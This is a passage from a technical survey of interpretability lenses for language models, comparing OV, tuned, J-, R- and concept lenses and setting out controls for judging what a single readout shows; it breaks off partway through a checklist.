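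In another example, the edit looks more like a word substitution. After an edit to "cucumber", Qwen3-VL-8B described a hare as a "Snowshoe cucumber (Cucumis sativus)". There is no such thing as a snowshoe cucumber, so "snowshoe" seems to be left over from "snowshoe hare". But the Latin name is correct for a cucumber, so the edit affected more than one word of the caption.

Earlier attempts to remove real objects had been less successful. Jiang and colleagues subtracted an object's text representation from the image tokens at one layer. This removed 83–86% of the objects the models had wrongly mentioned, but only 16% of correctly identified objects in InstructBLIP and 7% in LLaVA 1.5. Feucht and colleagues replaced the main subjects of photographs, which should be harder. But they also used newer models, edited every layer and added a competing object, so these results don't show that the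 lens caused the difference.

The comparison with raw unembedding rows is better evidence because it changes only the vectors. It shows that converting a token's row into the coordinates of the hidden states makes the edit more effective, but not that the conversion has to come from verbalization heads. Feucht and colleagues do not report edits with the inverse of a lens made from random heads or from all heads. The inverse of the all-heads lens might work too, since that lens also distinguishes images with and without an object. Feucht and colleagues report edits only for the two Qwen3-VL models, which leaves open whether the method works on Molmo2-7B and Llava-Next-34B.

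## How other lenses read the same hidden states

An OV lens multiplies a hidden state by a single matrix, taken from the weights of selected attention heads, before applying the unembedding. Most other lenses keep the unembedding but use a matrix that is trained or calculated from gradients. The methods also differ in what they can show and how much computation they need.

The hidden state at "Jordan" in the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of" illustrates this. According to Neel Nanda's *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), the model combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person there, and its MLPs then look up facts about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before it is clear which facts the text will need. As with "cardinals", the token lens should return the current token, "Jordan", and the logit lens a likely next word, perhaps "was". The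 concept lens should return words about the man, although nobody seems to have published its readout for this prompt.

### Maps trained on the model's own predictions

The tuned lens adds a trained correction to the logit lens. Each layer gets its own matrix $W_\ell$ and constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{readout}_\ell(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(x + W_\ell x + b_\ell)\big)$$

The tuned lens adds a correction to each layer's hidden state, computed with a learned matrix and bias. Both start at zero, which gives the ordinary logit lens. Training then adjusts them to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output probabilities. This requires a lot of text but no labels. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the tuned lens worked before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, but the logit lens didn't.

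At "Jordan", a tuned lens should return "was" at an earlier layer than the logit lens does. Training doesn't teach it to return "basketball", which counts as an error whenever the model predicts a different next word. A tuned lens can also return information that the hidden state doesn't contain yet. If one kind of hidden state usually leads to a certain prediction, the lens's learned map can output that prediction directly. Nanda's main objection to fitting a lens by regression is that the map picks up whatever later layers usually compute from a concept, along with the concept itself.

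The tuned lens also depends on the final prediction being a useful target. Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million image tokens, using four combinations of language model and vision encoder. Compared with the logit lens, the share of interpretable tokens rose by 1.8 percentage points for one combination and fell for the other three. One likely reason is that training on captions doesn't reward any particular prediction at an image token.

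Attention Lens, which Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a trained map for each attention head instead of each layer. It decodes the head's actual output, so its result depends on where the head attended, unlike an OV lens's. At "Jordan", it could show what a head had brought in from "Michael" or "athlete". Training a map for every head takes a lot of computation. In Llama-2-7b, a decoder the size of the unembedding for each of the 1,024 heads would take about 134 billion parameters in total, roughly twenty times as many as the model has.

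Some of the same researchers have since made trained lenses much cheaper. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, present OmniLens, which replaces the full matrix $W_\ell$ with a product of two thin ones:

$$W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here *A* has *r* rows, *B* has *r* columns, and α is a fixed scale. With *r* = 64 and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 3% of the parameters of a full matrix. OmniLens can also save memory by comparing the readout with the model's prediction on only part of the vocabulary. On GPT-2 Small, using the 256 most probable tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB but reduced accuracy, especially in early layers.

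These savings allowed Pettyjohn and colleagues to train 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, covering the residual stream, attention and MLPs in all 80 layers. They then used similar lenses to study toxic language in smaller models, counting how often toxic words appeared in each component's readouts. They also subtracted a "toxicity" direction from each component and measured how toxic the model's text was afterwards. In an eight-billion-parameter model, toxic words appeared least often in the readouts of the MLP outputs, but subtracting the direction there reduced the text's toxicity the most. Toxic words appeared often in the readouts of the MLP inputs, yet subtracting the direction there made the text more toxic.

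Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the best place to intervene on a behaviour is not necessarily where it is most visible. Across six types of component, they report a rank correlation of −0.43 between visibility and how well intervention works. With so few types, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so the MLP results are better evidence. The OCR score that selects verbalization heads also measures visibility, so the heads it selects may not be the best places to intervene.

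Their work also shows that a trained lens isn't unique. Reducing a trained full-rank lens for GPT-2 Small to rank 64 raised its error at the final layer by 54%, but a lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full-rank one. Two quite different matrices can give almost the same readouts because they only need to match on the hidden states the model produces. The individual directions in a trained lens may therefore be poor evidence of how the model is organized.

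### The J-lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It involves no training. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and this one gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of a hidden state on each number of a final hidden state. The J-lens averages these tables over many texts and positions:

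$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_t^{\ell}}\right] \qquad \text{readout}_\ell(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,x)\big)$$

The second formula is the OV lens formula with $J_\ell$ in place of *L*. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the top tokens as words the model is ready to output.

The average includes the current position and every later position $t'$, so the J-lens can return "basketball" at "Jordan". The word is unlikely to come immediately after the name but quite likely to come a little later. According to Nanda, the paper's ablations show that a J-lens restricted to a single position does only slightly better than the logit lens, so later positions account for most of the measured advantage.

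A tuned lens estimates what the model will probably end up predicting from a given hidden state, so its output can reflect processing that hasn't happened yet. The J-lens uses derivatives, which also helps to avoid this problem. It estimates what the model would become more likely to say if the hidden state contained slightly more of a concept. Nanda explains that such a tiny change doesn't set off all the further processing that a strong signal would.

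Gurnee and colleagues go further and argue that the J-lens gives access to a workspace, a set of directions in which the model keeps intermediate results for many different computations. Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". To answer "Paris", the model presumably has to work out "France", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the J-lens direction for such an intermediate word with the direction for another one changes the answer. In the middle layers, this worked significantly better than swapping the direction for the answer, so the effect can't come only from the similarity of "France" and "Paris".

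Nanda finds this evidence persuasive, though the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in his own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. He regards the J-lens as an approximation that will miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. In *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer of the much smaller GPT-2 models. It also returns only single tokens, so it can't label the number 22 in a model that splits numbers into digits.

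Fitting a J-lens takes, for each prompt, one backward pass per dimension of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts but found that ten worked almost as well. Nanda's group used four prompts to fit a J-lens for a model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

### All paths or selected ones

Information at "Jordan" can stay in the residual stream, pass through one head, or pass through several heads and MLPs in turn before it reaches a later prediction. The J-lens averages over all of these paths, while an OV lens isolates the step through a chosen set of heads.

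A simplified model makes the relation exact. Suppose it has attention layers but no MLPs or normalization, and hold its attention weights fixed. Let $B_k$ be the sum of the OV matrices of all heads in layer *k*. If two layers remain after the hidden state, the average over all pairs of positions is proportional to

$$(I + B_2)(I + B_1) = I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2B_1$$

Every head counts equally here because its attention weights add up to 1 at each position. The identity matrix *I* represents information that stays in place, and using it alone gives the logit lens. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the contributions of heads acting alone, and $B_2B_1$ is what heads in the second layer read from the output of heads in the first. A concept lens keeps only some of the single-head terms.

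Real models add many more terms, and the weighting changes. For instance, Nanda's group skipped the first four positions of each prompt, which reduces the share of heads that attend mostly to the first token.

The J-lens includes only the layers after the hidden state, so it changes from layer to layer. For the hidden state of "Jordan" at layer 20 of Llama-2-7b, the J-lens leaves out the many concept heads in earlier layers, while the concept lens still applies them.

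Averaging usefully weights each path by its effect on the model's output in ordinary text. But the average can't separate kinds of information. If "basketball" and "Jordan" both rank highly in a J-lens readout, the list doesn't show that one is a fact about the man and the other is part of his name. An OV lens can separate them to the extent that its heads specialize, because the researcher chooses whether to use concept heads or token heads.

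### The R-lens

J-lens readouts from early layers are often full of unrelated tokens. This could mean that those layers contain nothing to read, or that errors build up as the derivatives pass back through dozens of layers. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) tested the second explanation in *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers* by changing how the backward pass treats three operations.

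The first is normalization. If *r*(*x*) is the size by which the model divides a hidden state of *d* numbers, the ordinary derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac{x}{r(x)} = \frac{1}{r(x)}\left(I - \frac{x\,x^{\top}}{d\,r(x)^2}\right)$$

The subtracted term cancels any change along *x*, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalized value. The R-lens treats *r*(*x*) as a constant, which removes this term.

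The second change applies to the activation function in the MLPs, which multiplies an input *z* by a factor that depends on *z*; the R-lens holds that factor fixed. The third applies where the MLPs multiply two signals, *g* and *u*. Ordinary derivatives attribute the full product to each signal, for a total of 2*gu*, so the R-lens halves both attributions. All three rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among the inputs that produced it. They change $J_\ell$ from the model's true derivative into something closer to an account of where the model's output came from.

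The model's forward pass stays the same, and the added overhead is negligible. The lenses released as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* use 25 prompts for either version.

At "Jordan", the R-lens returned "basketball" at layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the J-lens. In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the R-lens returned "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. Blank and colleagues also tested both lenses on several kinds of prompt, including translations, misspelled words and rhyming couplets. They measured how often the expected word was among the top ten, averaged over layers. They tested ordinary models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest model of either type, but it did better on all the others, and the gap grew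 with model size.

The information in the early readouts appears to affect the models' answers. Blank and colleagues removed the direction for the intermediate word from the hidden states on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction.

It is less certain that the model has retrieved Jordan's sport by layer 4. The R-lens map includes later MLPs, so it might turn information about Jordan's identity into "basketball" before the model does. Removing that direction would then damage the answer even if the model had not yet retrieved the sport, because the answer still depends on the athlete's identity. Blank and colleagues trained probes to tell ten famous athletes apart, as a rough guide to how early any lens could succeed, and the R-lens came closer to this limit than the J-lens did. But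 these probes only show that the hidden state identifies the athlete. A probe for the sport, tested on athletes left out of its training data, would be better evidence of whether the model has retrieved the sport.

### Gong et al.'s Concept Lens

None of these lenses can return "Michael Jordan", because each one ranks single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a method for multi-token phrases. It is unrelated to the concept lens made from induction heads and does not use a selection of OV matrices. It works in two stages on top of an existing J-lens or R-lens.

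The first stage proposes candidate phrases. It takes tokens from the J-lens readout as possible first tokens, shows the model the original text, and has the model complete each one. "Black" might become "black hole" or "black coffee".

The second stage scores them. Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" wouldn't work, because "hole black" would get the same result. Instead, Gong and colleagues put each candidate *C* in a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." They average the hidden states over parts of that unrelated sentence, after subtracting what is normally there, to get a vector $v_C$. If $v_C$ is for the same layer as the hidden state *x*, the score is proportional to

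$$\frac{\text{norm}(J_\ell\,v_C)}{\|\text{norm}(J_\ell\,v_C)\|}\cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell\,x)$$

For each other layer, the method first converts $v_C$ so that it has nearly the same effect through that layer's J-lens. Ordinary tokens are scored on the same scale, so the scores for "black hole" and "black" can be compared directly.

Gong and colleagues checked the vectors by splitting 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". In all five models, the vector made from the pieces was closest to the J-lens direction of the original word at least 98% of the time. Simpler methods, such as averaging the vectors for the pieces, never exceeded 67%.

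The main test has 2,400 prompts that depend on an unstated concept. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model should think of "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". The measure is Rank@10, the percentage of prompts for which the concept is in the top ten at any of a range of middle layers:

| Model | With J-lens | With R-lens | Template Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
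| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 |
| Average | 36.6 | 54.5 | 21.7 |

Template Lens, which comes from the J-lens paper, scores a list of concepts fixed in advance. The list in this test had 38,400 entries but included only 25.7% of the right answers, so Template Lens could not have scored above that. When Gong and colleagues added the right answer to every list, the J-lens averaged 89%, the R-lens 90% and Template Lens 74%. Most of the difference in the table therefore comes from having the right answer among the candidates, as does nearly all of the R-lens's advantage over the J-lens.

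The model sees the original text when it proposes candidates, so a plausible phrase could come from the text and not from the hidden state. To reduce this risk, the score leaves out how likely the model was to propose each phrase. With the candidates held fixed, changing only the hidden state changed which candidate ranked first. Gong and colleagues also replaced one concept's vector with another's inside the model. In 16–59% of trials, depending on the model and lens, the new concept's answer was then in the top ten and the old concept's answer wasn't. With random directions, this happened in less than 2% of trials.

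This method could return "Michael Jordan" or "basketball player" for the hidden state at "Jordan". It can also find phrases that describe a whole situation. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle about ages, one of which contradicted itself. The readout favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

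Preparing Gong et al.'s Concept Lens for Qwen3.6-27B took 0.1 hours on an A100 GPU, given an existing J-lens. Template Lens needs 20–30 hours, plus at least $1,500 in fees for another model to build its list. Oracle Lens, another method from the J-lens paper, trains extra models to describe hidden states in free text, and Gong et al. estimate that preparing it would take 2,000–4,000 hours.

### Reading the weights alone

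Millidge and Black (2022) proposed a way to interpret an OV matrix without any hidden state. Their method finds a head's strongest directions by singular value decomposition (also used in the 256-direction version of the concept lens) and decodes them into tokens with the unembedding. It needs only the weights, with no text or training. The resulting token list is the same whatever the head attends to, so it can't provide information specific to "Jordan".

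Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, used the method on heads in Pythia-6.9B that influence whether the model repeats a false statement from the prompt or gives the true answer. Some heads were easy to interpret. Head 20.18, which favours the true answer, gave tokens for places and languages, the topics where it has the most effect. Head 24.5 gave words for English-speaking Commonwealth countries. Head 21.7 gave tokens about food, clothing and hobbies, although it mattered most for questions about organizations. Head 15.17, which most strongly favours repeating the false statement, gave mainly grammatical tokens with little meaning.

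The result for head 15.17 suggests that this method may work poorly for copying heads. A head that copies every word equally well has nearly equal singular values. Many other sets of directions would then describe the matrix about as well as the ones the decomposition picks, and there is no reason for any of them to match a topic. An OV lens avoids this problem because the hidden state determines which directions matter. Feucht and colleagues plotted the singular values of the concept lens but didn't decode its directions into tokens.

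### No shared test on text

No published study seems to have compared an OV lens with a tuned lens, J-lens or R-lens on the same text task. The word-analogy tests compare the concept lens only with raw hidden states and other sums of heads. The verbalization paper by Feucht and colleagues cites the J-lens but doesn't test it, and its comparison with LatentLens uses images. The tests described here of the J-lens, R-lens, OmniLens and Gong et al.'s Concept Lens don't include an OV lens.

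Llama-2-7b would be the obvious model for comparing the J-lens with the concept and token lenses, since rankings of its concept and token heads already exist. Fitting a J-lens to it with 25 prompts would take about 100,000 backward passes. A researcher could then repeat the word analogies with $J_\ell$ in place of *L*, using the same hidden states and possible answers, and run both lenses on the two-step questions from the R-lens tests. The J-lens should do better on those questions, because the model has to work out "Japan" rather than copy it from the prompt. The token lens should do better on "code" and "coding", where the written form matters more than what the model will output next. If the J-lens matched the concept lens on capitals as well, selecting heads would add little for tasks that depend on meaning.

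## What a readout is evidence of

Suppose that the concept lens returns "bird" for the hidden state at "inals" in a middle layer of Llama-2-7b. A reader might draw any of five conclusions, and each needs different evidence:

| Conclusion | What would establish it | Is a readout enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state contains the information in linear form | The score for "bird" separates new examples with and without birds | One is not, but many labelled ones are |
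| The chosen heads read the directions that contain it | More of the score comes from these heads than from comparable ones | Only alongside readouts from other heads |
| The heads would write it if they attended to that position | Forcing their attention there in the running model | Nearly, for heads in the same layer as the hidden state |
| The model uses it in this computation | Changing it at that layer and position changes the output | No |
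| The model represents the concept in general | The same result across wordings, languages and formats | No |

### Information in linear form

Without the divisor, the lens's score for "bird" is $w\cdot x$, where $w = L^{\top}G\,u_{\text{bird}}$. If this score is reliably higher in passages about birds than in other passages, the information is linearly present in $x$, because a weighted sum of its 4,096 numbers is enough to recover it.

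A single readout can't show this, since the same lens might return "bird" for every noun. Testing this requires labelled examples that weren't used to choose the heads. COCO photographs provide them for the verbalization lens. The closest equivalent for text is the word analogies, but these compare transformed vectors with each other and don't test readouts.

Here the lens has an advantage over a linear probe, a classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well by memorizing which words belong to which class. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label. If a probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its accuracy is little evidence that the hidden states encode the property. An OV lens isn't trained on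 labels, so it can't memorize them, but it may also detect less than a probe would.

Even a successful test would provide little evidence about the concept heads. The lens appears to be full-rank, so $x$ and $Lx$ contain the same linearly decodable information.

### Which heads produce the word

In a literal sense, the 80 heads between them also read everything in the hidden state, at least faintly. It is more useful to ask how much each head contributes to the score for "bird", which splits exactly into one term per head:

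$$w\cdot x = \sum_{(l,h)\in C_k} u_{\text{bird}}^{\top}\,G\,O_{(l,h)}V_{(l,h)}\,x$$

The raw terms can mislead. In an invented example, head 14.1 contributes 9 to a word's total score of 12, but it also contributes 8.5 for the average noun. The other 79 heads together contribute 3 for this word and −1 for the average noun. Head 14.1 accounts for most of the word's score but only 0.5 of the 4.5 points by which that score exceeds the average noun's.

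This breakdown is most useful for heads with several functions, such as 14.1 and 11.2, because the readout adds up everything these heads write without showing which function produced it. If "bird" drops off the list when a researcher leaves such heads out, the word may have little to do with concept copying.

### Hidden states the heads never read

For a head in the same layer as the hidden state $x$, $OVx$ is, apart from normalization, what the head would write if it put all its attention on $x$. For heads in other layers, the direct test is to force their attention while the model runs, as Feucht and colleagues did with the bird's wing in Qwen3-VL-8B.

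Some positions, such as a comma, may get no attention from any chosen head. The readout there describes something that never happens in the model. It is also less trustworthy because of how the heads learned. In effect, training adjusts an OV matrix according to

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial (OV)} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\;g_i\,x_j^{\top}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$. A position with almost no attention adds almost nothing to this sum, so training barely corrects what the head would write from it. A sensible word at a comma could mean that its hidden state resembles those the head does read, or it could be an accident. Publishing the attention weights next to a readout would tell readers which kind of position they are looking at.

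Applying a late head to an early hidden state raises a different problem, because the model never does this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the covariance of hidden states (how their dimensions vary together) differs more between layers that are further apart.

A sensible readout at layer 0, such as "cloud" for a patch of cloud, still supports the first conclusion in the table. It doesn't support the third, because the head's actual output depends on how the layers in between have changed the hidden state. A researcher could test the head itself by inserting the layer-0 vector as its input in layer 30.

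### Decodable but unused

Information can be easy to read from a hidden state even when the model doesn't use it. Several recent experiments have measured how often this happens with linear probes. Probes raise the same problem as a lens because the direction $w$ along which the lens scores "bird" is the same kind of object as a probe's weight vector.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct will answer "True" or "False" when it is instructed to lie. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though about two would be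 expected by chance.

They then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed 13–27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as the shared features did.

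The size of this gap is less certain than its direction. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The shared features also had an advantage because they were chosen partly for how sensitive the answer was to them. Still, alignment with a probe was a poor predictor of which features the model used.

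Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a starker contrast between what a probe can recover and what the model uses, on a task where the right computation is known. They trained transformers with two layers of one head each to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could partly recover how deeply nested the current position was (a correlation of 0.67 on harder versions of the task), but removing the depth direction had no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with one point for blocking a random connection.

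This doesn't quite prove that the models don't use depth. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys and found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the head attends, so the model may use the information to choose a position without copying it. An OV lens can't detect this use because it leaves out the query and key weights.

A head can also attend to a relevant position without contributing much. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The heads they call novelty heads attend mainly to the one symbol that doesn't repeat, which is the answer in five of the eight patterns. Yet removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B, about 16% of all the model's heads, lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads typically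 lowered it to below 50%. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when its output makes no difference.

Two sets of experiments give evidence that models use what the OV lenses read. The removal and cross-language patching experiments show that Llama-2-7b uses what concept heads write when they run normally. The edits to image tokens show that two Qwen3-VL models use something along the directions the verbalization lens picks out. Neither set tests the "bird" reading at "inals". Nobody appears to have changed a hidden state along a concept lens direction and measured the effect on text.

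### Empty readouts

When "bird" is missing from the list, the hidden state may still contain it. For instance, the heads' outputs might cancel when summed, or a late head might be too poorly suited to an early hidden state to extract it.

Even the model's own output can leave out information that its hidden states encode. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a linear probe with the model's yes-or-no answers to questions about whether one thing causes another, and finds that the hidden states can encode the direction of causation when the answers don't express it. Those answers come from the same unembedding that an OV lens uses for its last step.

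Some studies draw conclusions from what a lens doesn't return. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) applies the J-lens to a model whose prompt contains a false statement, and counts words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The lens gives no sign that the model treats the statement as false. This is consistent with the model treating it as true, but the model might also represent the statement as false in a way that the lens doesn't turn into those words. A positive control can help by checking whether the lens returns such words when the model clearly does treat a statement as false.

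How much a readout can tell us also depends on the layer. Barez and colleagues note that J-lens readouts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readouts are noisy, and later ones converge towards the model's output. No one has mapped such a range for concept lens readouts, so it is hard to tell whether an empty readout at layer 5 is evidence of anything.

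An invented example shows how unequal the two kinds of evidence can be. Suppose the lens returns "bird" for 40% of the hidden states that contain the information and for 1% of those that don't. If half of all the hidden states contain it, the probability that a given one does is

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.01}\approx 98\%\ \text{after "bird"} \qquad \frac{0.6}{0.6+0.99}\approx 38\%\ \text{after no "bird"}$$

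A researcher who saw "bird" could be nearly certain, while one who didn't see it would learn very little. The real rates for the concept lens are unknown.

### The same concept in another format

One readout covers a single case. To say that a model represents birds in general, a researcher would need to find the same representation when the word for bird is in French, when the text describes a bird without naming it, and when the prompt is a quiz instead of a story.

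Opiełka and colleagues ran a test of this kind on seven relations between words, such as "is the opposite of", in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. They built function vectors from the heads with the largest causal effects. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple choice. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so they depended far more on the format than on the relation.

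They then looked for heads whose outputs were more stable. For each head, they calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and measured how well these similarities matched a table of which prompts shared a relation. They call the sum of the best-matching heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads are not the concept induction heads of the concept lens. In each of the four models, the top five heads on this measure did not overlap with the top five by causal effect.

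The two kinds of heads were less clearly separated further down the lists, at least in smaller models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 28 heads ranked in the top 100 on both measures, compared with about ten expected by chance. In the 70-billion-parameter version, only six did. A lens with 80 heads in a model the size of Llama-2-7b is therefore likely to include some of both kinds.

Function vectors and concept vectors had different effects when Opiełka and colleagues added them to a model. In one prompt, adding the vector for "opposite" should have made Llama-3.1-70B answer "salty" with "sweet". The function vector did this when it came from English open questions. When it came from French ones, it made the beginnings of French words more likely, and when it came from multiple-choice questions, it made an opening bracket more likely. The concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35–54 percentage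 points in all three cases. But it had almost no effect without examples in the prompt, so it seems to strengthen a relation that is already active rather than start one.

These results are about relations, while the concept lens is supposed to return word meanings, so they may not carry over. They do show that choosing heads by causal effect in one format can select a representation tied to that format. Researchers chose the concept heads this way, using words after random tokens. The transfer from Spanish to Chinese is reassuring, but both prompts in that experiment were translation lists with the same layout.

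A stable representation isn't necessarily the one that determines the answer. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues studied repetition heads, which attend to the repeated symbols in a sequence. These heads also tended to score well as concept heads and were in similar layers, so they might have been building the model's representation of the pattern. Removing 130 of them lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, but the representation of the pattern in later heads was as consistent across formats as before (a score of 0.43, compared with 0.40), and a classifier could still identify the pattern every time.

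The drop in accuracy was 11 questions out of 200, and removing just 25 random heads from similar layers lowered accuracy nearly as much. The classifier was also right every time in all the other conditions, so its task was probably too easy to reveal moderate damage. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when using a lens to explain mistakes, because a lens on the later layers might have returned the right pattern while the model gave more wrong answers.

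An OV lens could go through the same kind of test. A researcher would collect hidden states for many concepts in several formats, subtract the average from each $Lx$, and calculate

$$\Delta = \overline{\cos}(\text{same concept, different format}) - \overline{\cos}(\text{different concept, same format})$$

where the bars stand for averages over all such pairs. A clearly positive value would mean that the transformed vectors depend more on the concept than on the format. The conclusion would still extend only to the formats in the test.

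### Common words and outlier dimensions

The failed replication of the J-lens on GPT-2 ran into two artefacts that could affect any lens. One involves word frequency. The replication scored each lens by how highly it ranked the model's own next-token prediction. These predictions are often common tokens like "the" or a comma, so a lens can score well by listing common tokens every time.

Token frequency accounted for much of how well both lenses ranked the right token in GPT-2. The model's final normalization adds the same vector to every hidden state, and the scores this vector gives to tokens had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of their frequency. Subtracting these scores worsened the right token's median rank at the first layer from 2,759 to about 41,000 for the J-lens and from 43 to 910 for the logit lens. The logit lens still did better than the J-lens at every layer.

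Llama-2-7b has no such constant, though frequent tokens could still rank higher because of how its unembedding rows are arranged. "Bird" is a fairly common word, so its rank means more if a researcher knows how it usually ranks.

The other artefact comes from a few dimensions with very large values. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them fillers. The entries it kept traced back to two of the outlier dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2.

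An OV lens can fail in the same way. If $\ell_j$ is column $j$ of the lens, then

$$Lx = \sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j\,\ell_j$$

When one $x_j$ is hundreds of times larger than the rest, $Lx$ points almost exactly along $\ell_j$ whatever the text is about, and the final normalization hides the unusual length. The published lenses may be more affected by this than the heads are, because the lens formulas leave out the gains, which in the model can shrink an outlier dimension before a head reads it.

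### The case for the lens

One argument for the method is that it uses the model's own weights. A trained probe can find a direction that no part of the model reads, but every OV matrix in the lens belongs to a head that reads hidden states.

This is an advantage, but a lens made from 80 random heads or from all 1,024 would have it too. The origin of the weights shows that each head could extract something from hidden states like those it attends to, but experiments are needed to test whether the sum of the heads extracts meaning.

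Another argument is that the lens isn't trained, which leaves much less room for overfitting. The researcher makes some choices, including the test that ranks the heads, the number of heads and the layer, but a trained matrix has 16.8 million entries to fit. Selection can still introduce bias without training, as it does with the OCR score.

The strongest argument for the readouts comes from interventions. Feucht and colleagues present their edits to image tokens as evidence that the verbalizations are more than correlations. The edits make similar readouts from the two Qwen3-VL models more credible, but they provide much less support for a concept lens readout on text from different heads in a different model.

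The defence works well for the claim that the information is linearly present, and reasonably well for the claim that the chosen heads can read it. To show that the model uses the information in a particular computation, a researcher needs to intervene in that computation.

### Checking a readout

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses reported that regions of the salmon's brain predicted social emotions. The paper warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

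For "bird" at "inals", a researcher should first write down the layer, the acceptable tokens (perhaps "bird", "birds" and "songbird") and the measure, such as the best rank among them. The following checks then cover the main alternatives:

1. **Matched random heads.** Build 200 lenses from random heads outside the top 80, taking as many from each layer as the concept lens does. If ten or more of them rank "bird" as highly, the result isn't specific to concept heads. This is cheap, because the hidden state stays the same and only the matrix changes.

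2. **All heads.** Repeat the readout with the sum of all 1,024 OV matrices. If "bird" ranks just as highly, the information is easy to read and selecting heads added nothing.

3. **Shuffled contexts.** Move "cardinals" between passages about birds, baseball and the Church, using at least 50 passages of each kind. The readout should follow the new context. Then put a neutral word in the same places, to find out whether the lens is only returning the topic. Finally, shuffle the labels of the passages and recalculate the accuracy, which gives the level to expect by chance.

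4. **Token frequency.** Average each token's score over several thousand hidden states from ordinary text at the same layer, and subtract this average before ranking. Count how many different tokens come first across those hidden states. If there are only a handful, replace the few largest dimensions with their averages and try again.

5. **The number of heads.** Build the lens with *k* = 20, 40, 80 and 160, and once more without head 14.1 or any head near the top of both copying rankings. A word that appears only at *k* = 80 is suspect.

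6. **An intervention at the same layer and position.** Let the text continue with "They are covered in" and measure the probability of "feathers". Then replace the hidden state at "inals" with

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x - m}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

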